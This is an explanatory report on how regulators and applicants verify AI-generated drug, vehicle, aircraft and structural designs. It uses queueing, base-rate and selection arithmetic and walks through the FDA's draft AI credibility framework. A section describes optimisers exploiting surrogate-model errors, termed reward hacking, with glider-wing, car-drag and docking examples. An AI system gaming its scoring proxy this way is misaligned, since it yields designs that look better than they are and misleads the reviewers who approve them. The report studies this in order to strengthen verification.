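# Verification bottlenecks for AI-generated designs in drug, vehicle and structural approval

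## How designs are approved and where AI enters

Most governments require evidence that a new medicine, car, aircraft or large structure is safe before the public may use it. The applicant (the company or person who seeks approval and is responsible for the design) gathers that evidence and usually submits it to a regulator or private certifier. In some systems, such as car regulation in the United States, the applicant keeps the evidence and declares compliance itself.

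These procedures developed around slow design work. A team of chemists or engineers spent months or years on a small number of options, and reviewers saw only those that the team had not ruled out. Software can now propose thousands of molecules and structural layouts, but verification has not sped up to match. Verification here covers all checking that a design meets its requirements, whether by calculation, simulation, physical test or review.

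### One candidate, from software to patients

A design goes through roughly the same stages from idea to use in every industry. Someone generates a candidate (a design not yet submitted to a regulator for approval) and screens it by computer. Candidates that pass go to a laboratory or become prototypes. The applicant then writes up the results as a submission, reviewers examine it, and if they approve the product, someone has to monitor it in use. Rentosertib, a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, has gone through many of these stages.

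The drug's designers used generative AI twice, first to pick out a protein called TNIK as a promising target and then to design a molecule that blocks it, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that once researchers knew the structure of one region of the protein, the AI system generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with a particular amino acid there. The final molecule also carries a water-repelling group that fills a deep pocket in the protein. In drug design generally, software then scores such molecules for properties like predicted binding and toxicity, and chemists make only those that score best.

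The molecule then reduced scarring in laboratory models of lung, kidney and skin fibrosis, and treated mice had better lung function than untreated ones. The team took 18 months to go from discovering the target to choosing a molecule for formal preclinical work. Healthy volunteers tolerated the drug in two phase 1 trials. In a phase 2a trial in China, doctors gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for up to 12 weeks. The patients also tolerated the drug, and rare side effects included liver toxicity and low potassium.

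Rentosertib does not have approval. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that as of October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed. Which drugs belong in that category is contested, because a company may use AI for one step or for all of them. The tracker's closest candidate to approval, zasocitinib, came from a mix of physics-based simulation and machine learning. Rentosertib is a clearer example, since AI identified its target and designed its structure.

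### Who decides, and who answers for the design

In the United States, the FDA decides whether to approve a drug. According to FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, the agency becomes involved only after the sponsor (the applicant, in drug regulation) has screened the molecule in animals and wants to test it in people. The sponsor then files an investigational new drug application, or IND, to request permission to give the unapproved drug to humans. The IND must contain animal safety data, information on how the company will make consistent batches, and detailed plans for the trials and the people running them. The sponsor waits 30 calendar days before starting the trials so that the FDA can check for unreasonable risks. After the trials, the sponsor submits a marketing application, which must show that the drug is safe and effective. Approval does not always protect the company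 from lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue a drug maker over inadequate warnings on a label that the FDA had approved.

Europe and the United States regulate new cars differently. Europe uses type approval, in which a government authority certifies a type of vehicle before sale and every vehicle built afterwards must conform to it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), designated laboratories called technical services carry out the tests, and the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle. The manufacturer is responsible for the approval even if it took no direct part in some stages of the design, so a carmaker cannot shift responsibility to the supplier of its design software. National authorities must now also spot-check vehicles already on the market, according to the German car industry association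 VDA. The United States relies on self-certification. The *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, states that the agency does not approve vehicles. The manufacturer certifies compliance, must exercise "reasonable care" in doing so, and faces civil penalties of up to $27,168 for each violation. It must also notify owners of defects and remedy them. SEMA, a trade association, tells makers of aftermarket parts that engineering analysis, physical tests and computer simulation can all support a certification. Since 1968, NHTSA has run its own compliance tests on products already for sale.

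Regulators normally review an aircraft part as a piece of a whole aircraft or as a change to an approved one. *Aircraft certification*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out four steps. First, the applicant presents the project and EASA fixes the requirements. Second, the two agree on how the applicant will show compliance with each requirement. Third, the applicant shows compliance through analysis, simulation, ground tests and flight tests. Fourth, EASA issues a type certificate. The third step takes longest. For large aircraft, applicants have five years to complete the whole project, though EASA may extend this period. EASA's experts examine the evidence in more or less detail depending on the risk. The design organisation also needs its own approval from EASA. The U.S. Code requires applicants to certify that the design data they submit demonstrates compliance.

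How much physical testing a part needs depends on how unfamiliar it is. *Proof of Structure* (2014), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sorts aircraft structures by how closely they resemble previously tested designs. For a near copy, analysis supported by the earlier tests is often enough. A structure with significantly different geometry or load paths counts as new and typically needs its own strength tests. Many AI-generated parts would probably fall into this category, since much of the software's value is in producing unfamiliar geometry.

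Approval of offshore structures involves a classification society, a private body that writes technical rules for ships and offshore structures and checks designs against them. *Classification societies* (2022), from the societies' international association, IACS, describes the procedure for ships: a review of the plans, surveys in the shipyard and at the factories that make key components, sea trials, and periodic surveys for as long as the ship stays in class. A society must have no commercial interest in building or operating the ships it classes. Its certificate confirms that a ship complies with the society's own rules but is not a warranty of safety, for which the owner keeps overall responsibility. A surveyor might come aboard only once in twelve months and can examine only a sample of the structure. For a novel design, a society may first grant Approval in Principle, which means that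 it has found the concept meets the rules, before the detailed engineering is done.

A local authority usually approves a building's design. In the United States, a city or county building department checks drawings and structural calculations against the building code, issues a permit, and sends inspectors to the site during construction. For larger buildings, a licensed engineer generally has to seal the structural drawings and take professional responsibility for them. Other countries give more of the checking to private inspectors or to a second, independent engineer. Each building is close to a one-off, so the evidence consists mostly of calculations rather than destructive tests of a full-size prototype. Many places require no further structural inspection once people have moved in.

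### What AI design tools do

"AI design" covers several techniques, some of them decades old. A generative model learns patterns from existing examples, such as known molecules or three-dimensional shapes, and produces new ones that fit a stated requirement. Rentosertib came from a model of this kind. Generative models in their present form are a product of recent machine learning.

Topology optimisation is much older; Martin Bendsøe and Noboru Kikuchi published a founding method in 1988. An engineer specifies a block of space, the loads on it, the points that hold it in place and a limit on mass. The software divides the block into small elements and works out which of them should contain material. In its commonest form the problem is to

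minimise *C* = *f*ᵀ*u*, subject to *K*(*x*)*u* = *f* and total mass ≤ *M*

where *x* records which elements are solid, *K* is the stiffness of the resulting structure, *f* is the load and *u* is how far each point moves under it. *C*, the compliance, measures how much the structure gives way, so the lowest value belongs to the stiffest design for its weight. The software solves the equations, removes elements that contribute little, in some versions restores others, and repeats. The results often look like bone or branches. They are only as good as the list of loads, and a shape that is ideal for ten load cases may be weak in an eleventh that the engineer left out.

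A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow simulation or experiment. Statisticians were fitting simple ones to experimental data in the 1950s, and engineers now often train neural networks as surrogates. These can save a lot of time, since a detailed simulation of a floating wind turbine can occupy a computing cluster for hours or days. But they can be wrong about designs unlike their training data. In a chapter of Lee, Su and colleagues' *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing*, Faez Ahmed, Wei Chen and Mark Fuge write that a model trained on the airflow around cars is unlikely to work for drone wings. They add that an engineer can test a conventional flow simulation by refining its mesh until the answer stops changing, while the error bounds of a machine-learned model are hard to interpret.

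The newest tools are language-model agents that run engineering software. Yu, Tao and colleagues built one and used it to design the floating foundation of a 20-megawatt wind turbine (*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, 2026). The agent turns written requirements into a geometric model, runs topology optimisation, scales the result up to the target size, and adjusts the dimensions of each member with particle swarm optimisation, a search method from the 1990s, while a simulator applies wind and waves. When a mesh degenerates or a stress exceeds its limit, the agent changes the settings and tries again. It also produces the drawings and the design report. Many of these methods predate current AI. The language model takes over the work between the programs, where an engineer used to move data by hand and work out why a run had failed. Yu and colleagues argue that this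 work held design back more than the quality of any single simulator did.

### AI as designer and AI as product

In all these cases, the product that needs approval is an ordinary object. Rentosertib is the same molecule whether a chemist or a computer proposed it, and a steel foundation contains no software whose behaviour could later change. In a driving system, by contrast, the AI is the product. It makes decisions on the road after approval, an update can change how it makes them, and a regulator has to judge its behaviour in situations that nobody listed in advance. The subject here is AI as designer, where a reviewer can in principle check the object and ignore where it came from.

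In practice, a design's origin does matter somewhat. Ahmed, Chen and Fuge observe that aviation regulators require an auditable chain of evidence, and that with a design from a black-box AI "it is unclear who signs off". This seems too pessimistic about legal responsibility, at least where the rules name a responsible party, as the European car regulation does. Their worry is stronger when applied to what the person signing knows. An engineer who drew a bracket can explain why a rib is where it is, but one who received the bracket from an optimiser may have only test results to offer, so approval has to depend more on those results. The distinction between designer and product also becomes less clear when an applicant submits an AI model's predictions as evidence, because the reviewer must then judge the model as well. Drug regulators have begun to write guidance for this situation.

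### Cheap generation and slow checks

The cost of generating candidate designs falls as computing gets cheaper. Yu and colleagues expect their system to explore thousands more at negligible marginal cost, but they call it "economically and logistically infeasible" to send every one to a classification society. They sent one, and the society's experts granted it Approval in Principle after three rounds of questions. It still needs detailed design, fabrication inspection and final type approval.

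Approval depends on test equipment and time as well as reviewers' hours. Aircraft makers need test rigs and specimens, and a strength test to ultimate load (the load a structure must survive without failing) often bends the specimen permanently, which limits how many load cases one specimen can serve. Drug developers have to wait for biological results, and designing a molecule with AI doesn't shorten a twelve-week dosing period. Epstein and Niazi (2026) write in *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* that once AI can find promising molecules quickly, testing and approval become the rate-limiting steps in getting treatments to patients. The effect of a growing number of candidates on queues and error rates depends on how selective the earlier, cheaper stages are.

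More computing power speeds up some verification, most obviously simulation. Both the European car regulation and the FAA's guidance allow simulation as part of the evidence. But the FAA considers computer models of complex aircraft structures reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them, and it defines a structure as new when analysis and earlier tests do not adequately predict its behaviour.

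## How volume, error rates and selection strain a fixed capacity to check

When simulation cannot settle whether a design is sound, someone has to test or review it, and the time for both is limited. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers on AI in software and chip design, found the same imbalance between fast generation and evaluation that is "slow, expensive, noisy, or incomplete". How much harm many more candidates would do depends on how busy the checkers already are, how rare good candidates are, how well easily computed scores track real quality, and how much evidence it takes to trust an automated check. A short formula covers each of these factors, with worked examples that use round numbers, not data from any agency.

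### Queues near full capacity

Suppose that submissions reach a review office at an average rate of λ a year, and that the office could finish μ a year if it were never idle. The simplest model in queueing theory has one team that takes submissions one at a time. They arrive independently at random moments, and the length of a review also varies at random (it follows an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones). As long as λ is below μ, the mean time from arrival to decision is

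*W* = 1/(μ − λ)

An office that can review 100 submissions a year spends an average of 3.65 days on each. At 80 arrivals a year, a submission takes about 18 days to get through, most of it spent waiting. At 95 arrivals it takes 73 days, and at 99 it takes a year, so increasing arrivals by less than a quarter makes the delay twenty times longer. The average number of submissions in the office, which is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there, rises from 4 to 19 to 99. Above 100 arrivals a year, the backlog grows without limit and there is no stable average. At 120 it grows by 20 submissions each year, so after five years a new submission has a full year's work ahead of it in the queue.

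The same steepness makes a little extra capacity very valuable to an office near its limit. With 99 arrivals a year, raising capacity from 100 to 104 cuts the mean time from a year to 73 days. With 50 arrivals a year, the same increase would save about half a day.

Submissions that come back for another round, as Yu and colleagues' offshore foundation did, use the same review capacity as new ones. If the average submission needs 1.25 reviews, and a repeat review takes as much work as the first, an office that can do 100 reviews a year can handle only 80 new submissions.

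The wait also depends on how much reviews vary in length. It would halve if every review took exactly the same time, while a mix of routine and very unusual designs can lengthen it. Modelling an office with several reviewers working in parallel requires a more complicated formula, but the delay still climbs steeply as λ approaches μ.

### Base rates and false passes

Most candidates never reach a regulator, because the applicant drops them after a cheap screen. Two numbers describe a screen's accuracy. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of good candidates that it passes, and its specificity, *c*, is the share of bad candidates that it rejects. If a share *p* of all candidates are good, then among those that pass, the share that are good is

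*P*(good | pass) = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

If a screen with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity tests 100,000 candidates, of which 1 in 100 is good, it passes 900 of the 1,000 good candidates and 4,950 of the 99,000 bad ones. Those 4,950 are false passes, meaning designs that clear a check without meeting the requirement. About 15% of the passing candidates are good. If only 1 candidate in 1,000 is good, the screen passes 90 good ones and 4,995 bad ones, so about 2% of the passing candidates are good.

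The screen is equally accurate in both cases, but an office that can check 100 designs a year would find about 15 good ones a year in the first case and about 2 in the second. Checking all the designs would take it more than 50 years in either case.

When good candidates are this rare, the share of passing candidates that are good depends mainly on the rate of false passes. Cutting that rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share from 2% to 15%, while perfect sensitivity would leave it at 2%.

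More volume does not necessarily lower *p*. Software that lists every molecule it can build from a set of parts will add mostly bad candidates, while a generator that has learned the features of good ones may raise *p*. The formula describes only the case where a larger search brings in a larger proportion of bad candidates.

An applicant can also run several screens in a row. Each one multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by *s*/(1 − *c*), which is 18 in the example. A second screen of the same quality would raise the 15% to about 77% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but in practice screens often make the same mistakes.

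*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) modelled drug research as a chain of screens whose results correlate. Each test had a predictive validity, the correlation between its result and the final outcome, such as approval. In one set of calculations, a tenth of the candidates were good, and each pass mark was set at the level the top tenth would reach. Finding each good candidate meant screening 14 with a single test of validity 0.9, 33 with two tests in a row at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6. Good candidates also made up a larger share of those that passed the single test than of those that passed either chain. With four tests at 0.3, finding each good candidate meant screening about 739, and roughly half of those that passed were still bad.

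Adding a test could even lower the share of good candidates when the new test correlated strongly with the earlier one and only weakly with the real outcome. An engineering example would be two simulations built on the same simplifying assumptions. They would agree with each other, but their agreement would be little evidence that the design works.

### Picking the best score

Designers often rank candidates and take the top of the list instead of keeping everything above a pass mark. Suppose that score and true quality both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with correlation ρ between them, and measure both in standard deviations from the average candidate. A candidate with score *y* then has an expected quality of ρ*y*. For the best-scoring of *N* independent candidates this gives

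E[quality] = ρ × *m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Candidates scored, *N* | *m*(*N*) | Expected quality, ρ = 0.5 | Expected quality, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 3.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 3.89 |

Picking from 100 candidates with the better score gives an expected quality of about 2.0, compared with about 1.9 from 10,000 candidates with the worse one. The worse score would need roughly 20,000 candidates to match that, because *m*(*N*) grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of *N*, while expected quality rises in direct proportion to ρ. Starting from 1,000 candidates at ρ = 0.5, scoring ten times as many adds about 0.3 to expected quality, about the same as raising ρ to 0.6.

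The top-scoring design is also worse, on average, than its score suggests. If the correlation between score and true quality (ρ) is 0.5, the top scorer among 10,000 candidates has an expected score 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, but its expected quality is only half that far above. The gap grows with the number of candidates, so an applicant who reports the winning score without that number gives the reviewer an inflated estimate of the design's quality.

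Scannell and Bosley found much the same trade-off using a pass mark instead of a single winner. They varied throughput and validity, measured as a correlation, over a wide range, once with 1 good candidate in 100 and once with 1 in 100,000. Over much of that range, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased the share of good candidates more than testing ten times as many did. When the correlation was very low, extra throughput had almost no effect on that share.

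Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. Yet over the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and the cost of testing compound libraries against proteins later fell tenfold. Scannell and Bosley suggest that approvals per dollar fell because the laboratory models that best predicted results in patients had already yielded good treatments, so research moved on to diseases whose models predict badly.

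This is a hypothesis backed by a calculation. Scannell and Bosley concede that real estimates of predictive validity will be "at best, educated guesses". When they repeated the calculation with non-normal distributions, the results were often, but not always, similar. The arithmetic seems solid insofar as a correlation describes how a test works. The historical explanation is much less certain, since much else changed in drug research over those sixty years.

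Later experiments on library size seem at first to suggest the opposite. They use docking software, which estimates how well a molecule fits into a pocket of a protein. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares screens of 2.6 billion and 7 million molecules against the same receptor. The larger library contained about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules and yielded stronger binders and a higher hit rate among the top scores. None of the hits from the smaller library measurably activated or suppressed the receptor, but the team tested only 34 molecules from that library, which the paper acknowledges is too few. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites other evidence that hit rates and potency improve with library size.

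These results fit the formula, in which a larger *N* always helps at a fixed ρ. They don't test the trade-off between volume and validity, because the comparison varied the library's size but not the score's quality. In addition, the outcome was laboratory activity, which docking may predict better than it predicts benefit to patients.

Scannell and Bosley call it impossible to test the validity of laboratory models directly, because many candidates would have to go through several models and then all be given to people. They recommend measuring validity with drugs whose effects in people are already known. More of this could still be done. *Translational assessment instruments for preclinical to first-in-human decision-making* reviewed tools that help researchers decide whether a drug is ready for its first human trial, and found that only some of them focus mainly on predictive performance.

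### Why optimisers find a surrogate's errors

In the selection formula, ρ stays the same however long the search continues. That is reasonable for ranking a fixed list, but it can fail badly when an optimiser uses the score to choose the next design. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* draws this distinction for molecules: a score's flaws do limited damage when chemists use it to rank finished candidates, and more when a generator uses it as a target.

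Write a surrogate model's prediction for a design *x* as

*ŷ*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *e*(*x*)

where *f* is the true performance and *e* is the surrogate's error. The optimiser looks for the highest *ŷ*, and it gains as much from a flattering error as from a real improvement. Close to the training data most of the gain is real, but a long search tends to end further away, at a design where the error happens to be both large and flattering. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* describes it as a known risk when prediction models guide molecular design.

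*An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* shows how quickly a model's accuracy can fall on molecules unlike its training data. The model explained about 60% of the variation in activity against thrombin, an enzyme in blood clotting, for the 962 test molecules that resembled the training set, but none of it for the 76 that did not. An optimiser rewarded for novelty will often propose molecules like those 76.

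Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect experimentally in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*. In one test, they optimised a small glider's wing and flight controls together so that it would land in the shortest possible distance. The surrogate was NeuralFoil, a neural network trained on the output of the aerodynamic program XFoil. NeuralFoil is about a thousand times faster than XFoil and gives a confidence value between 0 and 1 for each prediction. The team ran the optimisation with and without a rule that confidence must stay above 0.6 throughout the flight, then checked both wings in XFoil.

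Without the rule, the surrogate predicted a landing cost of 160, against 192 with it. Lower is better, so the unrestricted wing appeared 17% better. But the surrogate's confidence had dropped almost to zero, and the upper surface of the wing section crossed the lower one, so nobody could build the wing. XFoil failed to reach a solution at 92% of the operating points near the flight path. Where XFoil did reach one, the surrogate's median error was 13%. With the rule, confidence stayed at 0.97 and the median error was 3.5%.

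A confidence limit rejects any design for which the surrogate's predictions are uncertain, including good ones, and it depends on the confidence values being right. It also can't correct errors in XFoil, which is itself a simplified model of a real wing.

The problem is milder for cars. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (Seiler, Talabot and colleagues, 2026) used several methods to change car bodies until a surrogate predicted 30% less drag. Full simulations of 20 cars per method showed reductions of about 14% to 21%. Some of the shortfall arose because the surrogate predicted only the drag from air pressure, while the full simulations also included friction. Several of the methods with the largest reductions in full simulation smoothed the cars into blobs or absorbed the wheels into the body. A better surrogate would not have prevented this, because these shapes did have lower drag and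 the optimiser was not required to keep the wheels.

Surrogates can also underestimate the final design's performance. In *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model*, Wei, Dufour and colleagues (2026) trained four surrogates on different sets of wing sections and optimised a standard section against each. In three of the four cases, the surrogate predicted a lower lift-to-drag ratio for the final shape than simulation then gave. The final shapes were better when the surrogate was more accurate. The surrogates' R² values along the optimisation path, where 1 would be perfect agreement with simulation, were 0.20, 0.33, 0.80 and 0.96, and the simulated ratios of the final shapes were 5.8, 6.6, 6.9 and 7.7 respectively. Four cases are few, but the pattern is what the selection formula would predict.

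One of those runs also got worse with more searching. With the surrogate that scored 0.33, the ratio climbed to about 7.5 and then fell. Surrogate error is a likely cause. Another may be that the optimiser worked on a difference between squared drag and squared lift instead of the ratio itself.

The choice of target affects how much error an optimiser can exploit. In tests on wing sections, *ShapeBench* (2026) found that NeuralFoil and XFoil differed by at most 2.67% on the best designs when the task was to reduce drag across several flight conditions. When the task was to maximise the ratio of lift to drag at a single condition, they differed by about 9% on the best design and about 18% on some intermediate designs. Dividing one prediction by another magnifies the errors in both. A design that has to do well in several conditions also benefits less from a large error in any one of them.

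*Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which a molecule generator optimized only for docking scores. The best-scoring molecules were heavy and greasy. Such molecules tend to dissolve badly and stick to many proteins besides the intended one. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* explains how this can happen. A generator adds long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein, which inflates the score but makes a worse drug.

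A surrogate's average accuracy on ordinary designs is poor evidence of its accuracy on a design that an optimiser found by searching its predictions. Reviewers have to check such a design with something the optimiser did not use, such as a different kind of simulation or a physical test.

### How many random checks a gate needs

One way to deal with high volume is to let an automated gate decide which designs pass and have people check only a random sample. Suppose that a share *q* of the passing designs are sound. The chance that *n* randomly chosen designs all turn out sound is *q*ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *q* is at least some target *q*₀, the checkers need a clean run long enough that

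*q*₀ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *q*₀

To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of designs would pass, a reviewer needs 29 checks without a failure. A target of 99% takes 299 checks, and 99.9% takes 2,995. The 95% means that if the true share were below the target, a run of passes that long would happen less than one time in twenty.

If one of the checked designs turns out to be unsound, the plan needs 46 checks instead of 29 for the 90% target, and 473 instead of 299 for the 99% target. The checkers must decide beforehand how many failures they'll accept, because the stated confidence no longer holds if they keep sampling until the numbers look good enough.

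One success proves little. By the same formula, the lower bound on *q* is only 5% after one success (*n* = 1), compared with 74% after ten successes out of ten. Yu and colleagues put a single design, an offshore foundation, through an automated gate before sending it to a classification society. Although the society's Approval in Principle is good evidence about that foundation, it is very weak evidence about the next thousand designs.

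Sampling has a large advantage at high volumes because the number of checks does not depend on how many designs go through approval. The same 299 checks are enough for ten thousand designs or ten million. The office with a capacity of 100 checks a year would need three years to complete them.

However, the result applies to the gate as a whole, not to each design. If 99% of ten thousand passing designs are sound, a hundred are not, and nobody knows which. A company choosing molecules for its next laboratory test can accept that, but a city approving buildings probably can't.

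The sample also has to be random, and the human checks have to be accurate. If reviewers catch only half of the unsound designs, 29 clean checks support a claim that about 80% of designs are sound, not 90%. The count restarts whenever someone changes the gate or the generator, because the earlier sample came from a different population. If a developer updates the software every few months, reviewers may never finish 299 checks before the next version arrives.

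### What the formulas leave out

The queue formula is based on reviewers working at the same speed however many designs are waiting. Real reviewers may hurry as the queue grows, so delays level off but errors increase. Suppose 1 design in 100 is good and a check has 90% sensitivity. If haste lowers its specificity from 95% to 90%, the share of passing designs that are good falls from 15% to 8%. This decline would not be visible if the regulator reported only its average review time.

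*W* is also a long-run average. If the queue starts empty, the average wait takes a decade or more to approach 73 days at 95 arrivals a year, and centuries to approach one year at 99 arrivals. A real office will change its staff and rules long before then, so its delays have to be measured.

Applicants also have good reason to hold back weak candidates, because they pay for tests, fees and the staff who answer questions. Yu and colleagues, for example, submitted only one foundation. Easier generation may therefore bring few extra submissions, and better ones. But an applicant who knows exactly how a screen works can adjust designs until they pass, and the screen's specificity on those designs will be lower than its measured specificity on ordinary ones.

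The selection formula assumes that the *N* candidates are independent. Ten thousand shapes from one generator may be small variations on a few dozen ideas, which would make the effective *N* far smaller. Developers also usually take several candidates forward instead of one, which recovers some of the quality lost by selecting on a poor score. Quality is rarely a single number, since a bracket has to be strong, light, cheap to make and easy to inspect, and a drug has to be effective and safe.

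Sampling counts every failure equally, whether it is a missing dimension on a drawing or a weld that will crack. It can also miss a fault that all the designs share. If the applicant's list of loads omits one load case, for example, every foundation designed from that list has the same weakness. Reviewers who used the applicant's list could check all 299 designs and find nothing wrong, while reviewers with their own list would probably find the weakness in the first few.

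## How drug regulators handle a molecule designed by AI

Drug reviewers rely mostly on test results that weren't available to the design software. Researchers make the molecule and test it in cells, animals and eventually people. A docking score may be wrong about how well a compound binds, but that error doesn't change how toxic the compound is in a rat, so the animal study is still an independent check. The FDA can therefore review a molecule without asking how it was designed.

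The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft guidance published in January 2025, covers AI models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and office tasks such as drafting a submission. A company that designed its molecule with a generative model has nothing to justify under the guidance unless it also offers an AI prediction as evidence, for instance to support doing fewer animal studies.

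The same model can be used on both sides of this line. A toxicity predictor that ranks ten thousand candidates is a discovery tool. If the sponsor later submits the predictor's output in place of an animal study, the FDA expects proof that the predictor is accurate. That proof may be misleading if the generator also used the predictor as a target and exploited its errors, as happened with the glider wing. The draft calls for sponsors to explain how their test data apply to the model's intended use, so a reviewer could raise the problem there. But the reviewer would first need to know that the predictor had guided the design, and sponsors have little reason to mention it because the draft excludes discovery.

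### What the FDA checks before the first human trial

Federal regulations do not require an investigational new drug application (IND) to explain how the sponsor found the molecule. The filing includes animal data, manufacturing information, trial plans, a brochure for the trial's doctors on what is known about the drug, and a record of any earlier use in humans. FDA toxicologists compare the proposed starting dose with the doses that harmed animals, chemists look at purity and stability, and physicians look at how the trial will monitor its participants. An unfamiliar structure makes the work harder, whether AI or a chemist designed it, because reviewers have fewer related drugs to compare it with.

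The trial may begin after the 30-day wait unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one under way. The agency can hold a phase 1 trial if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, if the brochure is misleading or incomplete, or if the IND contains too little information to judge the risk. It can hold a later-phase trial for the same reasons, or because the trial's design clearly cannot meet its objectives. A partial hold might rule out only the highest dose. The sponsor can respond with new data or a changed protocol, and the FDA aims to answer at least 90% of complete responses within 30 days.

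The queue formula doesn't fit this process, because the law doesn't let a backlog of unreviewed INDs build up. If the number of INDs doubled and the number of reviewers stayed the same, new trials would still wait about 30 days. Reviewers would have half as much time for each IND, so they would miss more hazards or perhaps issue more holds for "insufficient information". Outsiders would find this hard to detect. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 leaves out IND reviews, since the agency's deadline agreements with industry do not cover them.

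### Seven steps for judging an AI model

When a sponsor uses AI to produce evidence, the draft guidance recommends a credibility assessment. Credibility means justified trust in a model's performance, and the sponsor assesses it separately for each context of use, which is the question the model helps to answer and the role its output plays in the answer. The FDA took the main concepts from V&V40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote for physics-based simulations of medical devices.

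The guidance illustrates the first three steps with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose, although the data showed that some were at low risk. The sponsor now wants to use an AI model to identify participants who can go home. In Step 1, the sponsor states the question of which participants can safely go without inpatient monitoring. In Step 2, it defines the context of use. The model will predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and its output alone will determine whether that person stays under observation for the 24 hours.

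Step 3 is to rate the model's risk, which combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the result of a wrong answer would be, taking into account how likely that result is. For Drug A, influence is high because the decision relies on the model alone. Consequence is also high because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The model's risk is therefore high.

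In a second example, the manufacturer of Drug B, an injectable, wants an AI camera system to check the fill level of every vial. The consequence is high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low and its overall risk is medium. A sponsor can reduce a model's influence by collecting other evidence, but building better software does not reduce the consequence, which depends on the question rather than the model.

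Step 4 is to write a plan for establishing the model's credibility. The FDA's examples stop before this step, but its recommendations are detailed enough to continue with Drug A. The sponsor would describe the model's inputs, structure and training, and where the data came from. The sponsor would then test the finished model on data not used to develop it, perhaps from a different trial, and report every performance estimate with a confidence interval. The FDA may ask for little of this for a low-risk model, and for all of it and more for a high-risk one.

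The most important error for Drug A is a false pass, where the model labels a participant low-risk and that participant then has the reaction. The draft gives no numerical limit for such errors. If the sponsor wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 participants labelled low-risk would have the reaction, the sampling formula requires test data on 299 such participants, none of whom had it. Most phase 1 trials enrol fewer people than that. Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute, because if the reaction is rare, a model that labels everyone low-risk is nearly always right.

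In steps 5 and 6 the sponsor carries out the plan and writes a report that includes any departures from it. The sponsor may include the report in a submission or keep it on file for inspectors. Step 7 is to decide whether the model is good enough for its context of use. If it isn't, the sponsor can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously or develop it on more data, add safeguards, change the modelling approach, or give up the proposed use.

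For Drug A, the sponsor could have a physician confirm each decision to send someone home. That would formally reduce the model's influence, but a physician who nearly always accepts the model's answer adds little protection. The draft sensibly asks sponsors to test how well the human and the AI perform together. For models that stay in use after approval, such as those in a factory, it also recommends continued monitoring, and retesting when changes affect performance.

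This approach should save reviewers' time where an error would do little harm, but it leaves a lot to judgement. "High" and "low" have no fixed boundaries, so a sponsor and the FDA may rate the same model differently. The draft therefore urges sponsors to discuss the risk rating and the plan with the agency early, and those meetings take reviewers' time.

### A draft that companies already follow

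In June 2026, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page still listed the guidance as a draft. The guidance would not be legally binding even if finalized. In Troutman Pepper Locke's *Navigating FDA's 2025 AI Guidance* (2025), the lawyer Kyle Dolinsky says that some FDA guidance remains in draft for years and a few drafts are never finalized, but companies still use them when they have no other guidance.

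Some companies may be following this guidance too strictly. Tala Fakhouri, who worked on AI policy at the FDA and now advises drug companies at Parexel, a contract research firm, told the reporter Brittany Trang that the agency meant the guidance to be flexible, but that industry was reading it as conservatively as possible. If that is common, sponsors may be doing more verification than the FDA wants, or avoiding AI evidence that the agency would accept. This is one former official's impression, and Fakhouri's employer sells advice on the subject.

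The draft drew more than 100 comments, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. PhRMA, the main US drug lobby, supported leaving out models that do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies, and wanted the FDA to state that it has no authority over them. It also asked the FDA to define "model" and to distinguish further between models with different degrees of autonomy.

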